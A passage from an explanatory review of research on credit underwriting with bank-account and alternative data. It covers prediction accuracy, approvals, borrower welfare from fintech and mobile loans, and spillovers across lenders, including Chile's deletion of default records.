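|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 17% | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.011 |
| Young firms | 18.9% | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.009 |
| Older firms | 15.9% | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.012 |
| Owners with low scores | 22.3% | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.015 |
| Owners with high scores | 14.4% | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.012 |
| Young firms, owners with low scores | 25.4% | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.023 |

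The gain was no larger for young firms as a whole than for older ones. It was about twice the average for young firms whose owners also had low scores, a group of 3,180 loans. But even with bank data, the model ranked those firms less accurately than the baseline ranked firms overall.

Detecting gains this small requires a large sample. A 2025 test of bank statements in Malaysia had 611 applicants. If 15% of them had defaulted, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, more than five times the 0.011 gain in the table. Testing two models on the same people cancels part of that error, but a study of this size could still easily miss a gain that small or show one that isn't real.

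In a separate regression, Howell and colleagues measured how each variable related to default, holding the others constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in money coming in was associated with a default rate 4.9 percentage points lower for young firms with low-score owners and 2.8 points lower for other firms. The same increase in withdrawals was associated with a rate 3.7 points higher for young firms with low-score owners and 1.0 point higher for other firms. Frequent low balances also predicted default. Once the model included low balances, the number of overdrafts and rejected payments did not clearly improve the prediction.

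The study probably understates how useful bank data is for screening, because both lenders had already used it to choose borrowers. Signs of distress such as overdrafts were about five times as common among applicants as among the firms that got loans. But the baseline included only the owner's credit score from the bureau file, so a lender with the full file would have less to gain. Plaid and the card network Visa helped fund the study, and Plaid earns money from connecting lenders to account data.

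#### Whose risk estimates fell

Howell and colleagues also compared the 10% of borrowers whose estimated risk fell the most when the model used bank data with the 10% whose estimated risk rose the most. Firms with low-score owners made up 64% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of 3.6. For young firms with low-score owners, the ratio was 7.6.

These ratios don't measure the benefit to a typical firm. Both models used the owner's score and the firm's age. If both were calibrated for low-score owners, their average risk estimate for those owners would be the same. The biggest falls in estimated risk tend to be in high-risk groups because their estimates start higher.

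Suppose a baseline model assigns a 25% risk to each of 100 low-score firms and a 10% risk to each of 100 high-score firms. Bank data then shows that 20 of the low-score firms have a risk of 5% and the other 80 a risk of 30%, while 10 of the high-score firms have a risk of 28% and the other 90 a risk of 8%. Both group averages stay the same. Low-score firms account for all 20 of the biggest falls in estimated risk and 10 of the 20 biggest rises, a ratio of 2. A lender with a 15% cutoff would now approve 20 low-score firms instead of none, even though the other 80 look riskier than before.

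### Did lenders with bank data approve more people?

*Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) compares real lending decisions from an online platform that sent each small-business application to several of its 111 participating lenders. Because these lenders received the same application, differences in their decisions cannot come from differences between applicants.

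The researchers first inferred which lenders used cash-flow data. For each lender, they predicted approvals with a model based mainly on the credit score, then added bank-statement variables. If the added variables improved the predictions, the researchers counted the lender as a cash-flow lender. About 70% of lenders met this test, and the researchers confirmed by hand that these lenders required bank statements.

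Being sent to a cash-flow lender rather than a score-based one raised the chance of approval for owners under 40 by 2.4 percentage points relative to older owners, when the average chance was about 20%. The difference was largest for people with middling credit scores. Hair and colleagues attribute it to credit scores rewarding a long borrowing history, which younger people have had less time to build. Within low-score groups, younger owners' cash flow was no better than older owners'.

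Greater willingness to take risk does not seem to explain the effect, which was larger among lenders with conservative standards and also appeared at a lender that assigned applications to its loan officers at random. The researchers also checked business survival for about 46,000 applications. Young owners' businesses did not have a lower survival rate when their applications went to cash-flow lenders, which suggests that these lenders were not approving weak firms. This is only indirect evidence that the extra loans were sound, because the researchers had no repayment records for the platform's loans and a business can survive while failing to repay.

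This is stronger evidence of wider access than either FinRegLab study, because lenders actually made the decisions. It does not independently confirm the 2025 prediction results, since Hair and colleagues used the same two lenders for those results.

### What the way a firm is paid reveals

The American studies based their predictions on the content of transactions. Ghosh and colleagues looked instead at the choice between cash and digital payment, using applications to Indifi, an Indian lender that makes unsecured loans. Software used the label on each transaction in the applicants' bank statements to classify it as cash or cashless, and the researchers calculated the cashless share of each firm's payments by value.

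Among firms of similar size, age and location whose owners had similar credit scores, those with a cashless share one standard deviation higher had a default rate 2 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 13%. They were also 2 percentage points more likely to get a loan, and their loans were 14% larger, with interest rates 0.5 percentage points lower.

Outgoing payments were more informative than incoming ones. The link between payments and loan terms was also stronger when the records identified the other party than when payments were anonymous or combined. Both results fit the explanation that cash can hide money diverted from the business.

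A third factor, such as better education, could make a borrower both prefer digital payments and be more reliable. To address this problem, a 2021 draft by Ghosh and colleagues used India's sudden withdrawal of most of its banknotes in 2016. New notes reached some bank branches, known as currency chests, before others. Firms that banked at these branches had easier access to cash, so they moved to digital payments less than other firms in the same district. Firms that had a higher share of cashless payments because of their branch were more likely to get a loan.

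That test supports the claim that using digital payments affected the lender's decision. It is weaker evidence about repayment, since firms that switched only because their bank branch lacked notes had not become more honest or better run. If every firm switched, the choice to use digital payments would no longer help lenders identify careful owners, but the payment records would still be useful.

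### When customers can take their data elsewhere

Banks can see their own customers' accounts, and open banking lets customers share that data with other lenders and financial apps. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, counted 49 countries with policies to support open banking and found that adopting such a policy led to more investment in fintech companies.

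Detailed evidence comes from the UK, where open banking helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small firms form new relationships with fintech lenders. ESCP's *Unlocking the Power of Bank Deposit Data*, a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, reports a 25% increase in these new relationships, but the percentage does not show how many firms gained. Among consumers, the credit benefit was greatest for people who had missed bill payments. People already looking for a loan have the most reason to share their data, so the consumer result is harder to interpret than the one for firms, where researchers could study a specific change in policy.

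In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam studied applications to a large German online lender that let people choose whether to share their account data. Applicants with lower credit scores were more likely to share, probably because they had the most to gain from offering other evidence, while people with excellent scores could get a good rate without it. Sharing raised the chance of approval and lowered the interest rate, and those who shared defaulted less often.

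### Products on sale, and the American rules

Credit bureaus and score makers have built products that use cash-flow data. By 2019, Experian Boost was adding phone and utility payments from consumers' bank accounts to their credit files, with their permission. FICO, Experian and the data aggregator Finicity had also announced UltraFICO, a score that uses factors such as how long an account has been open and whether the customer keeps cash in it. VantageScore released a score combining bureau and bank data in 2024, and Experian launched a Cashflow Score in 2025.

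Experian and FICO published early statistics on their first products, based on sample populations. These figures come from the seller and usually describe how many people's scores would change. They are not evidence that lenders approved those people or that the borrowers repaid. Among the American studies here, only the platform test by Hair and colleagues measures what happened to approvals.

Other claims also rest on weaker evidence than they may appear to. In a press release on PR Newswire, FinRegLab announced that bank data and lending platforms were expanding mission-based lenders' lending to minority-owned firms, but the research on those lenders was qualitative. The CFPB has argued that cash-flow data may give a better picture of a consumer's ability to repay than a credit score. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper's summary, *CFPB Releases Blog Post Favoring Use of Self-Reported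 Cash Flow Data*, the bureau matched answers from its 2019 household survey to credit records. Self-reported finances are a much rougher measure than bank transactions.

American lenders obtain account data through a commercial network of aggregators that developed over several decades without federal regulations requiring it. In 2024 the CFPB issued rules on consumer-authorised data transfers, which lenders and banks were to start applying in 2026. According to Howell and colleagues, by June 2025 opponents had challenged the rules in court and the bureau itself was trying to get them vacated. The rules as issued would not cover business accounts, so the small firms in the studies above would still depend on commercial arrangements.

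### Who could lose

People and firms that deal in cash have thinner account records. A market trader paid in notes may be as reliable as a shopkeeper who takes cards, but the lender sees less of the trader's income and may treat the cash itself as a warning. The Indian banknote test is a clear example of this unfairness. The test is valid only because a firm's branch had little to do with the firm's quality, so some firms lost access to loans partly because their branch was well supplied with notes. Some lenders in FinRegLab's 2019 study accepted pay stubs, invoices and bills, which can help people without a bank account.

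Applicants whose accounts show strain can also do worse under cash-flow underwriting than their credit scores would suggest. In the 2025 small-business study, older firms whose owners had high scores made up 64% of the borrowers whose risk estimates rose most and 23% of those whose estimates fell most. Lower-income consumers lost approvals in Zhao and Cochran's simulation of a strict lender.

How much harm this does depends on how lenders use the information. Some use cash-flow data just to reconsider applicants who failed the first screen, so the data can only add approvals. On the platform that Hair and colleagues studied, cash-flow lenders were much more likely to approve applicants whom the cash-flow model rated much safer, but no less likely to approve those it rated much riskier. These lenders seem to have used the data more to approve applicants than to reject them.

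People who decline to share their account data are harder to protect, because a lender may take the refusal as a sign of higher risk. Suppose four equal groups of applicants have default risks of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%, and the lender can't tell them apart. At a 5% cost of funds, it charges everyone 16.7%, the break-even rate for the average risk of 10%. If the two safest groups share their data, their rates fall to 9.4% and 14.1%. The average risk of those who don't share is now 14%, so their rate rises to 22.1%. The 12% group then shares too, because doing so lowers its rate to 19.3%. Only the riskiest group is left, at 25%. Someone with a 4% risk who refuses to share on principle would also pay close to 25%.

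The example assumes that people know their own risk and that sharing has no drawbacks for them. Many German applicants with good scores evidently did not bother to share, so in practice refusing is not necessarily a sign of high risk. But lenders can also charge more to applicants who refuse. In 2022 the British bank Shawbrook offered a discount on loans to applicants who shared their account data (Fairchok, 2022, *UK lender discounts its rate for consumers sharing open banking data*).

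Sharing account data could even make every borrower worse off, according to a theoretical model by He, Huang and Zhou (2022). If the data makes fintech lenders much better than banks at judging risk, banks compete less for fear of lending to borrowers the fintechs have turned down, and the fintechs can charge more. Giving borrowers control over their data doesn't prevent this, because lenders draw conclusions from who chooses to share it. A model that Babina and colleagues fitted to UK data gave a milder result. In it, open banking brought in new lenders and increased competition for loans, but higher prices for riskier customers and for those who value their privacy offset part of the benefit.

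## Were borrowers better off for having the loans?

A lender can count approving more people as a success if they repay. The models predict repayment, and most of the research on accuracy, approvals and prices covers nothing beyond that. But repayment doesn't show whether a loan helped the borrower, because someone can repay a loan that harmed them or default on one that left them better off.

Repayment records don't show whether a loan left the borrower better off. Suppose a nurse borrows $300 to repair the car she drives to work. She keeps her job, then falls ill and stops paying with $100 still owed. A student borrows $300 to buy a phone and repays $345 on time, but only by skipping the electricity bill, and is charged a $60 reconnection fee. The lender records a default for the nurse and a success for the student, and a model trained on these records will favour applicants like the student.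 Late fees can widen the gap between the lender's interests and the borrower's, because a customer who always pays late may be more profitable than one who pays on time.

We can assume that people who choose a loan gain from it only if they know the price and can foresee their own behaviour. Researchers therefore try to measure what happened afterwards, either by looking at later missed payments, debts and credit scores or by asking borrowers how they are doing. To measure the effect of borrowing itself, they need to compare borrowers with similar people who got no loan, because comparing fintech borrowers with bank borrowers only tests one kind of lender against another.

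### American platform borrowers after the loan

Di Maggio and Yao (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, compared fintech loans with loans from traditional lenders. They used credit bureau records on 3.8 million unsecured personal loans made from 2012 to 2017 and followed the borrowers for 15 months. Fintech loans were 1.1 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than similar loans from traditional lenders to similar people in the same ZIP code and month. That difference is large relative to the average rate of 1.4%.

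Di Maggio and Yao then matched each fintech borrower with a very similar borrower from a traditional lender and tracked how their credit files changed. In the first two quarters after the loan, fintech borrowers' credit scores rose by about 10 points relative to the others. Their total debt also fell by about $3,000 at first. Both gains disappeared within a year. The table compares the two groups four quarters after the loan.

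| Outcome | All fintech borrowers | Those paying high interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Behind on any account | +5.8 points | +8.4 points |
| Credit score | −0.9 points | −12 points |
| Total debt | +$5,355 | +$8,390 |
| Revolving debt, mostly credit cards | +$367 | +$1,547 |

A loan can raise a borrower's credit score without reducing her debt. For example, a borrower might owe $7,000 on credit cards with a combined limit of $10,000 and use a $5,000 loan to pay them down. Her card balances would fall from 70% to 20% of her limit, which would raise her score, but she would still owe $7,000 in total. If she then ran the cards back up to $7,000, she would owe $12,000.

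Di Maggio and Yao think many borrowers did something like this. Fintech borrowers were also slightly more likely to buy a car in the first months after the loan. The damage was worst among people with low credit scores or thin credit files. Fintech lenders had less to worry about. Their interest rates tracked later defaults more closely than traditional lenders' rates did, so they had probably priced in much of the extra risk.

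In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang matched about one million borrowers on one large American platform with neighbours whose credit scores, card balances, incomes and other debts had followed the same path over the previous three months. One comparison group had applied to a bank but opened no new account. Another had taken out a bank loan of the same type.

| Platform borrowers' outcome | Compared with unsuccessful bank applicants | Compared with bank borrowers |
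|---|---|---|
| Card balances, quarter of the loan | −42% | −13% |
| Credit score, quarter of the loan | +21 points | +14 points |
| Debt other than mortgages, two years later | +30% | +6% |
| Chance of default on credit cards, two years later | +96% | +65% |

Card balances returned to their old level within a year. Two to six months after the loan, banks raised card limits, but only for borrowers who had paid down their cards and seen their credit scores improve. The banks were apparently responding to the higher scores.

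Borrowers rarely defaulted on the platform loan itself. Chava and colleagues suggest that borrowers kept up with it at the expense of their bank debts. The platform would therefore have trained its model to treat these as good loans, even as the borrowers' finances got worse and other lenders took the losses.

### Did the loans cause the trouble?

Neither study assigned loans at random. People may turn to a platform because they expect trouble that their credit files do not yet show. If so, some would have defaulted even without the loan. Chava, Paradkar and Zhang argue that a hidden weakness is unlikely to explain both the early improvement and the later decline, but someone who expects to lose a job might well tidy up their debts first. The journal version, *Impact of marketplace lending on consumers’ future borrowing capacities and borrowing outcomes* (Chava, Ganduri and colleagues, 2021),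 puts more weight on selection and concludes that platforms know less about their borrowers than banks do.

In an earlier draft, Di Maggio and Yao (2019) used a court ruling to get better evidence of cause and effect. In May 2015 a federal appeals court covering New York, Connecticut and Vermont exposed many fintech loans there to state limits on interest rates. Fintech lending to riskier borrowers in those states fell by about 17%, and banks did not replace it. Delinquency and debt among fintech borrowers then fell compared with borrowers in other states. Part of that drop could reflect the riskiest people no longer being in the pool, and it doesn't show that those who lost access were better off. Di Maggio and Yao cite Danisewicz and Elard's 2018 study of the same ruling, which linked the loss of access to personal bankruptcies.

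Two studies of the platform Prosper found no harm. In *Marketplace Lending and Consumer Credit Outcomes* (2019), Federal Reserve economists Dore and Mach linked applications from 2013 to 2016 to credit bureau files and compared people who took a Prosper loan with applicants who did not. The borrowers' delinquency rate was 1.1 percentage points, or 11%, lower than the other applicants' after one year and 1.8 points lower after three. By then the borrowers also had 13% more debt, much of it in mortgages. Among people who had not owned a home when they applied, borrowers were 7 points more likely to have a mortgage. *Home is Where Your FinTech Loan is*, a 2026 conference presentation, also treats unsecured fintech loans as a route to a mortgage.

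Dore and Mach offer two reasons why their results differ from those of Chava and Paradkar. First, Prosper accepted only people with credit scores of at least 640, while about a quarter of borrowers on the platform Chava and Paradkar studied were subprime. In a 2018 version of Chava and Paradkar's study, the extra defaults came entirely from that subprime group. Second, the comparison groups differ. Delinquency rose sharply after people applied to Prosper, whether or not they borrowed, which suggests that people apply when they expect difficulty. Comparing borrowers with other applicants allows for this.

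Their comparison group, though, may have differed from borrowers in ways that affect repayment. Investors fully funded more than 98% of loan requests, but only 74% became loans, so most people in the group had turned the loan down, found money elsewhere or failed a later check.

Balyuk (2019), in *Financial Innovation and Borrowers*, used a Prosper rule to make a cleaner comparison. Prosper issued a loan only if investors pledged at least 70% of the amount requested, so the chance of getting one jumped by 40 percentage points at that threshold. Applicants just above it spent the money and did not pay down their credit cards, but banks still raised their credit limits, and Balyuk found no rise in delinquency. Higher limits for borrowers who had not paid down their cards conflict with the explanation that banks were responding to temporarily higher credit scores. Balyuk thinks banks took the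 loan itself as a sign that the borrower was creditworthy.

Balyuk could follow only people who applied to Prosper more than once. Dore and Mach found that one-time applicants' credit scores fell by 14 points over the following year, compared with 2 points for repeat applicants. Balyuk's sample may therefore have missed many of the people who got into trouble. Balyuk tested for this bias and concluded that it made the results look weaker.

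These studies show little sign that platform loans harmed Americans with good credit. The signs of harm are stronger for people with low scores, although nobody has shown how much of their later trouble the loans caused. However, *Invisible Primes* reports better later outcomes for low-score borrowers with short credit histories on Upstart.

### Phone loans at more than 100% a year

In parts of Africa, lenders use automated scoring to offer tiny loans by phone to people with no credit file. Researchers there have measured the effect of borrowing more directly, because some lenders approve everyone above a fixed score, and one agreed to approve applicants at random.

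The loans are expensive. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, put typical rates for such loans at between 138% and more than 1,000% a year. A simple conversion from a fee to an annual rate is:

annual rate = fee × 365 / length of the loan in days

| Lender | Fee | Annual rate | Typical loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | 7.5% for 30 days | 91% | about $5 |
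| Kutchova, Malawi | 10% for 15 days | 243% | about $4 |
| Smartphone lender, Nigeria | 15% to 22% for 28 days | 195% to 287% | about $15 for a first loan |

The Kenyan figure leaves out compounding. Someone who renewed the loan every month and added each fee to the debt would owe about 140% more than they borrowed after a year. But a $15 loan for 28 days at 22% costs only $3.30. Whether that is a good deal depends on what the borrower would otherwise have gone without.

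#### Kenya

M-Shwari offers savings accounts and loans through the mobile payment network M-Pesa. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan, who should be nearly alike in other ways. About 34% of those eligible borrowed, and the loans did not replace other credit.

People just above the eligibility cutoff were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut back on other spending after a setback such as an illness or lost income. The standard error was 3.0 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 12 points. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*, which gives the sample as 6,000 people, those eligible also spent more on education. They did not save more or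 own more productive assets. In conference slides, Suri reports that the loans had no effect on overall consumption or employment.

#### Malawi

The phone company Airtel relaunched its Kutchova loans in July 2019. A scoring firm rated about 590,000 customers based on their mobile payments. Those who scored at least 834 could borrow, and their first loan was usually about $1.40. For *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (2023), Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson surveyed about 4,000 people with scores close to the cutoff.

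Crossing the cutoff raised the share who borrowed by 34 percentage points and the share satisfied with their finances by 12 points, from 55%. Effects on a broader index of financial security, on savings and on other borrowing were too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The gain in satisfaction is hard to explain by borrowing alone. If it came only from the 34% who borrowed, satisfaction among them must have risen by about 35 points, to around 90%, yet they borrowed an average of only $5.70 each over nine months. Some people may have felt better just knowing they could borrow, or chance may have contributed, since satisfaction was the only one of several outcomes that clearly improved.

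Lenders can also profit from borrowers' bad experiences, as happened with Kutchova. Borrowers repaid 38% of the loans on time, repaid another 47% in full but late, and made no repayment on 11%. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but it charged 12.5% after 15 days and a further 10% after another 15. Brailovskaya and colleagues found that the most profitable customers were those who paid late and incurred these fees. About a fifth of the late loans were settled within a day of the deadline, mostly because Airtel took the money from the borrower's account and added the fee.

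Only 29% of borrowers knew the basic fee. Brailovskaya and colleagues therefore ran a separate randomised experiment with about 26,000 newly eligible customers, some of whom received a 15-minute phone lesson on the cost of borrowing. The lesson improved their knowledge, but also raised the share who borrowed by 1.9 percentage points, from 40.6%, and the share who ever defaulted by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%. It did not clearly improve on-time repayment. The lesson used Airtel's published late fee, so customers who took it still did not learn the true price.

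About 90% of borrowers said they liked the product, and 12% regretted a past loan. Defaulting had milder consequences than it might elsewhere, because Airtel had not reported defaulters to credit bureaus, though it excluded them from further loans.

#### Nigeria

The Nigerian study comes closest to testing how a risk cutoff affects the people it excludes. The lender scored applicants using data from their smartphones and normally approved only those who scored above a threshold. From August 2019 to February 2020, Björkegren and colleagues enrolled 46,937 new applicants in an experiment. The lender approved a random half regardless of score, unless they triggered a fraud check, and treated the rest as usual. It also randomly varied the size of first loan offers, from about $3 to $36.

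About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants by phone. Among people below the threshold, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by $30 on average and reduced borrowing from friends, family and moneylenders. Their score on an index of life satisfaction and depression improved by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. Income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks and women's economic power did not change measurably. Offering a larger first loan made no clear difference to any of these outcomes. The conclusions are the same in the journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025).

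That improvement in well-being is surprisingly large for so little extra borrowing. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers averaging $956, adjusted for local prices, improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations. The extra borrowing in Nigeria was $86, adjusted the same way, and borrowers had to repay it. The researchers suggest that small sums matter more when people receive them at the moment of need.

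Timing may also explain part of the result. At the time of the survey, applicants still owed 46% of what they had borrowed, so many of them had benefited from the loan without yet bearing its full cost. The survey reached only about 3% of the people in the experiment, and the researchers reweighted the answers because response rates differed slightly between the groups.

There was little sign that the loans trapped borrowers. On average, borrowers estimated a 62% chance that they would borrow again within 30 days, but only 42% did. Inexperienced payday borrowers in the United States, by contrast, underestimate their chance of borrowing again. About 23% of the borrowers surveyed defaulted at least once, yet 94% of those surveyed did not regret taking a loan from the lender.

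### Mexicans with no credit history

Machine learning could extend this kind of access to larger credit lines. For *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard, a Mexican credit card company part-owned by the delivery app Rappi. Their data cover 686,277 applicants without a credit score and include repayment records for 136,062 cards that the company issued to these applicants under simple rules.

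The model used delivery orders, device details and other alternative data, and reached an AUC of 0.752. The AUC was higher for frequent users of the app, at 0.777 for people with at least 27 orders and 0.707 for those with two or fewer. Separate models for men and women would have approved 12.3% of the women a single model rejected and rejected 4.0% of the women it approved, with about the same overall default rate of 10%.

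This is good evidence that a lender can identify reliable borrowers without a credit score. But the study measures repayment and doesn't show whether the cardholders benefited. A later version, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), adds the lender's revenues and costs and finds that the lender earns about as much using a model that predicts profit as one that predicts default. Neither model predicts whether borrowers benefit. RappiCard planned to start lending with the researchers' model, so a follow-up could compare the people the model approves with similar people just below its cutoff.

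### The borrower just inside the cutoff

When a lender loosens its cutoff or adopts a more accurate model, the people who gain access are often close to the cutoff, so the average effect across all borrowers is a poor guide to the effect on them. The Kenyan and Malawian results apply directly to people near the cutoff, and both suggest a small benefit or none, with no measurable harm. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Park, Blumenstock and Robinson, 2022) reviewed eight studies and found none with a statistically significant negative effect. However, only three had rigorous results on welfare, and Blumenstock and Robinson each worked on one of those.

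An average effect near zero can also hide serious losses for a minority. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* notes descriptive evidence of debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection, which the causal studies may have missed because they cover a few major providers. Those providers' customers were also better educated and better off than the national average. Some of the harm may come from how quickly loans are paid out. Park and colleagues describe a Mexican lender that charged up to 478% a year. Its borrowers repaid more often when they had to wait longer for the money.

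The African results do not transfer easily to the United States. A Malawian who defaults on a $1.40 loan mainly loses access to more loans of that size. The average American loan in Di Maggio and Yao's data was about $8,500, repaid over more than three years, which is large enough to push someone into default on other debts and lower their credit score for years. Balyuk's study, which has the cleanest cutoff of the American ones, covers applicants who mostly had good credit, so its results may not hold for subprime borrowers whom a new model admits.

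A more basic problem with using predicted repayment to decide who gets a loan is that it may exclude the people who would gain most. In the Nigerian experiment, among applicants the lender approved at random, well-being improved more for those with low credit scores than for those with high scores, and more for the unemployed than for people with jobs. The sample was too small to make these differences statistically reliable.

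## What happens to everyone else in the market?

When one lender adopts a better model, the mix of applicants at its competitors changes, and so do the terms those competitors can offer. Most of the studies so far followed a single lender's applicants, so they could not detect this. Fuster and colleagues simulated a whole mortgage market, but every lender in it used the same model.

### One lender gets a better model

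Suppose lenders A, B and C compete for 900 people who look alike on a standard credit report. A third have a 2% chance of default, a third 8% and a third 26%. No lender can tell them apart, so all three charge 19.3%, the break-even rate for an average default risk of 12% and a 5% cost of funds.

Lender A then builds a model that recognises the safest group, and offers that group a 15% rate. All 300 accept. The applicants left for B and C have an average risk of 17%, so the break-even rate for both lenders rises to 26.5%. If B later learns to recognise the middle group and offers them 20%, C has only the riskiest applicants left. It would need to charge them 41.9% to break even, which is above the 36% price limit, so it stops lending.

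| Who can tell applicants apart | Rate at 2% risk | Rate at 8% risk | Rate at 26% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lender | 19.3% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| A recognises the safest group | 15% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| B also recognises the middle group | 15% | 20% | No loan |

Economists call this adverse selection, where the lender that knows less ends up with the customers its rivals did not want. In the second row, people in the middle group pay 7 points more although neither their finances nor their lender's model has changed. A study of lender A alone would find higher profits, cheaper loans and no one worse off. Even the safest group gets only part of the benefit, because lender A could break even on them at 7.1% but has no reason to charge so little until a second lender can recognise them too.

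*A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that when some banks screen more strictly, the remaining pool of borrowers gets worse, which gives banks more reason to screen strictly. The size of such effects in practice is less clear. *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch* (Darmouni, 2020) estimated adverse selection among American companies that had to find a new lender during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and found some, but too little to explain the collapse in lending. The study covered syndicated loans, which groups of banks make jointly, and the effect could be larger among households with little credit history.

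More competitors do not necessarily solve the problem either. A screening model costs about the same to build for 20,000 loans as for 100,000, so a lender with a small market share has less reason to pay for a good one. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* summarises evidence from car loans that high-risk borrowers pay more where more lenders compete.

### Deleting default records in Chile

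The clearest measurement of how information moves credit from some people to others comes from Chile, where lenders lost information. In February 2012 Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose unpaid debts had totalled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) the previous December. The law cleared the records of 2.8 million people, 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) studied how everyone's borrowing changed.

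Banks could still use the banking regulator's shared database to see how people had repaid other banks, but they lost the record of unpaid department-store cards, bounced cheques and other debts outside the banking system. In the registry, someone with a deleted default now looked the same as someone who had never defaulted. The deletion happened only once, and within three years new defaults had brought the number of people in the registry almost back to its old level.

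Liberman and colleagues had both the bank data and the deleted records. They trained one random forest to predict default from both sources and another from the bank data alone. The difference between a person's two estimates shows how much the deletion should have changed a bank's assessment of that person's default risk. Without the deleted records, estimated risk rose for 61% of people, because people without defaults outnumber those with them.

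Suppose 100 people look identical in the bank's data. Eighty have a clean record and a 5% risk of default, and 20 have an unpaid store card and a 20% risk. With the registry, the bank's break-even interest rate is 10.5% for the first group and 31.3% for the second. Without it, the bank charges everyone 14.1%, based on their average risk of 8%. In Chile, the people whose estimates rose most had clean records but small loans and low incomes, and were less likely to own a home. They resembled the defaulters the law was meant to help in the data the banks still had.

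To measure the effect on borrowing, Liberman and colleagues compared both groups with people whose estimates barely changed. Borrowing in all three groups had moved in parallel before the law.

| | Estimated risk fell | Estimated risk rose |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the estimate | −29% | +22% |
| Average borrowing beforehand | 141,000 pesos | 215,000 pesos |
| Change in borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |

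The average winner borrowed about 16,600 pesos ($33) more, and the average loser about 13,800 pesos less. But the published averages imply that losers outnumbered winners by more than three to one. Total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. It fell by 4.2% among people on lower incomes, so a law intended to widen access to credit reduced total lending to poorer borrowers.

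Liberman and colleagues also estimated that the deletion left borrowers and lenders worse off overall, raising the losses from adverse selection by 66%. That figure is less certain than the borrowing results, because the researchers could not see the interest rates on individual loans and had to assume how banks set prices. It also leaves out the protection that forgiving defaults gives people who have never defaulted, who may lose a little credit now but still value that protection in case they default later.

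A better model gives banks information, which is roughly the opposite of what the Chilean law did. The comparison is imperfect, since the law affected all banks at once and a new model usually starts at one lender. But the Chilean results do show that a change in information can hurt people whose own records did not change. When Liberman and colleagues removed gender from the data in a further simulation, the estimates rose disproportionately for women. This matches Coots and colleagues' finding that a model without access to sex overcharged women on the American platform.

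### Lenders that make the same mistakes

Lenders can also affect each other's customers when their models are equally good but wrong about the same people. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (October 2026), a theoretical working paper by Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, analyses this case. Their July 2025 draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, contains the mathematics.

In the model, every borrower is either good, and repays, or bad, and defaults. Each also has an opacity, ω, from 0 to 1, which is how hard it is for a lender to tell which type they are. An opaque borrower need not be hiding anything, and could be a sound business with irregular income. Each lender chooses a precision, α, also from 0 to 1, and more precision costs more. All lenders share a parameter β, which sets the balance between wrongly approving bad borrowers and wrongly refusing good ones. A lender judges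 people correctly if:

good borrower: ω < β + α(1 − β)

bad borrower: ω < (1 − β) + αβ

If β = 0.5, a lender with a precision of 0.2 recognises good borrowers whose opacity is below 0.6, and one with a precision of 0.6 recognises those below 0.8. If opacity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first lender refuses 40% of good borrowers and the second refuses 20%. The first lender also refuses every good borrower the second refuses, so 20% of good borrowers are refused by both. If the two lenders' errors were independent, only 8% (0.4 × 0.2) would be refused by both, although each lender would be exactly as accurate as before.

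*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model in which borrowers apply to the cheapest lender first and try a more expensive one after each refusal. When lenders' errors are independent, the market has a fairly smooth range of lenders and rates, but when their errors overlap, it splits into three groups. The first group charges a low rate and does basic checks. The second consists of specialists that spend heavily on precise assessments, serve good borrowers who are harder to assess and charge more. The third lends to anyone who applies, at very high rates. If a quarter of its customers default and it recovers nothing from them, it must charge 40% to earn 5%.

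Everyone in the baseline model eventually gets a loan, so shared errors raise rates for the borrowers whom every lender misjudges. The average rate can rise even if each type of lender charges less. If 80% of borrowers pay 8% and the rest pay 20%, the average is 10.4%. If the rates fall to 7% and 18% but only 60% of borrowers get the lower one, the average rises to 11.4%.

The model also reverses part of the three-lender story. Low-rate lenders mistakenly approve some of the bad borrowers who are hardest to spot. Those borrowers leave the pool, so the specialists who pick next can lend only to good ones. Lenders that pick later are therefore worse off when an earlier lender's underwriting model improves, and they can benefit when it gets worse.

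The effect of new technology depends on which borrowers it helps lenders assess. In their 2025 draft, Farboodi and colleagues treat AI as making the most opaque borrowers cheaper to screen. New lenders then take some of those borrowers from the indiscriminate lenders, which cut their rates to keep lending. Data sharing, by contrast, makes relatively transparent borrowers cheaper to screen. Borrowers who pay the highest rates gain if data sharing covers only the most transparent borrowers and lose if it covers a wider range, because their rates depend on how many bad borrowers the cheaper lenders leave behind.

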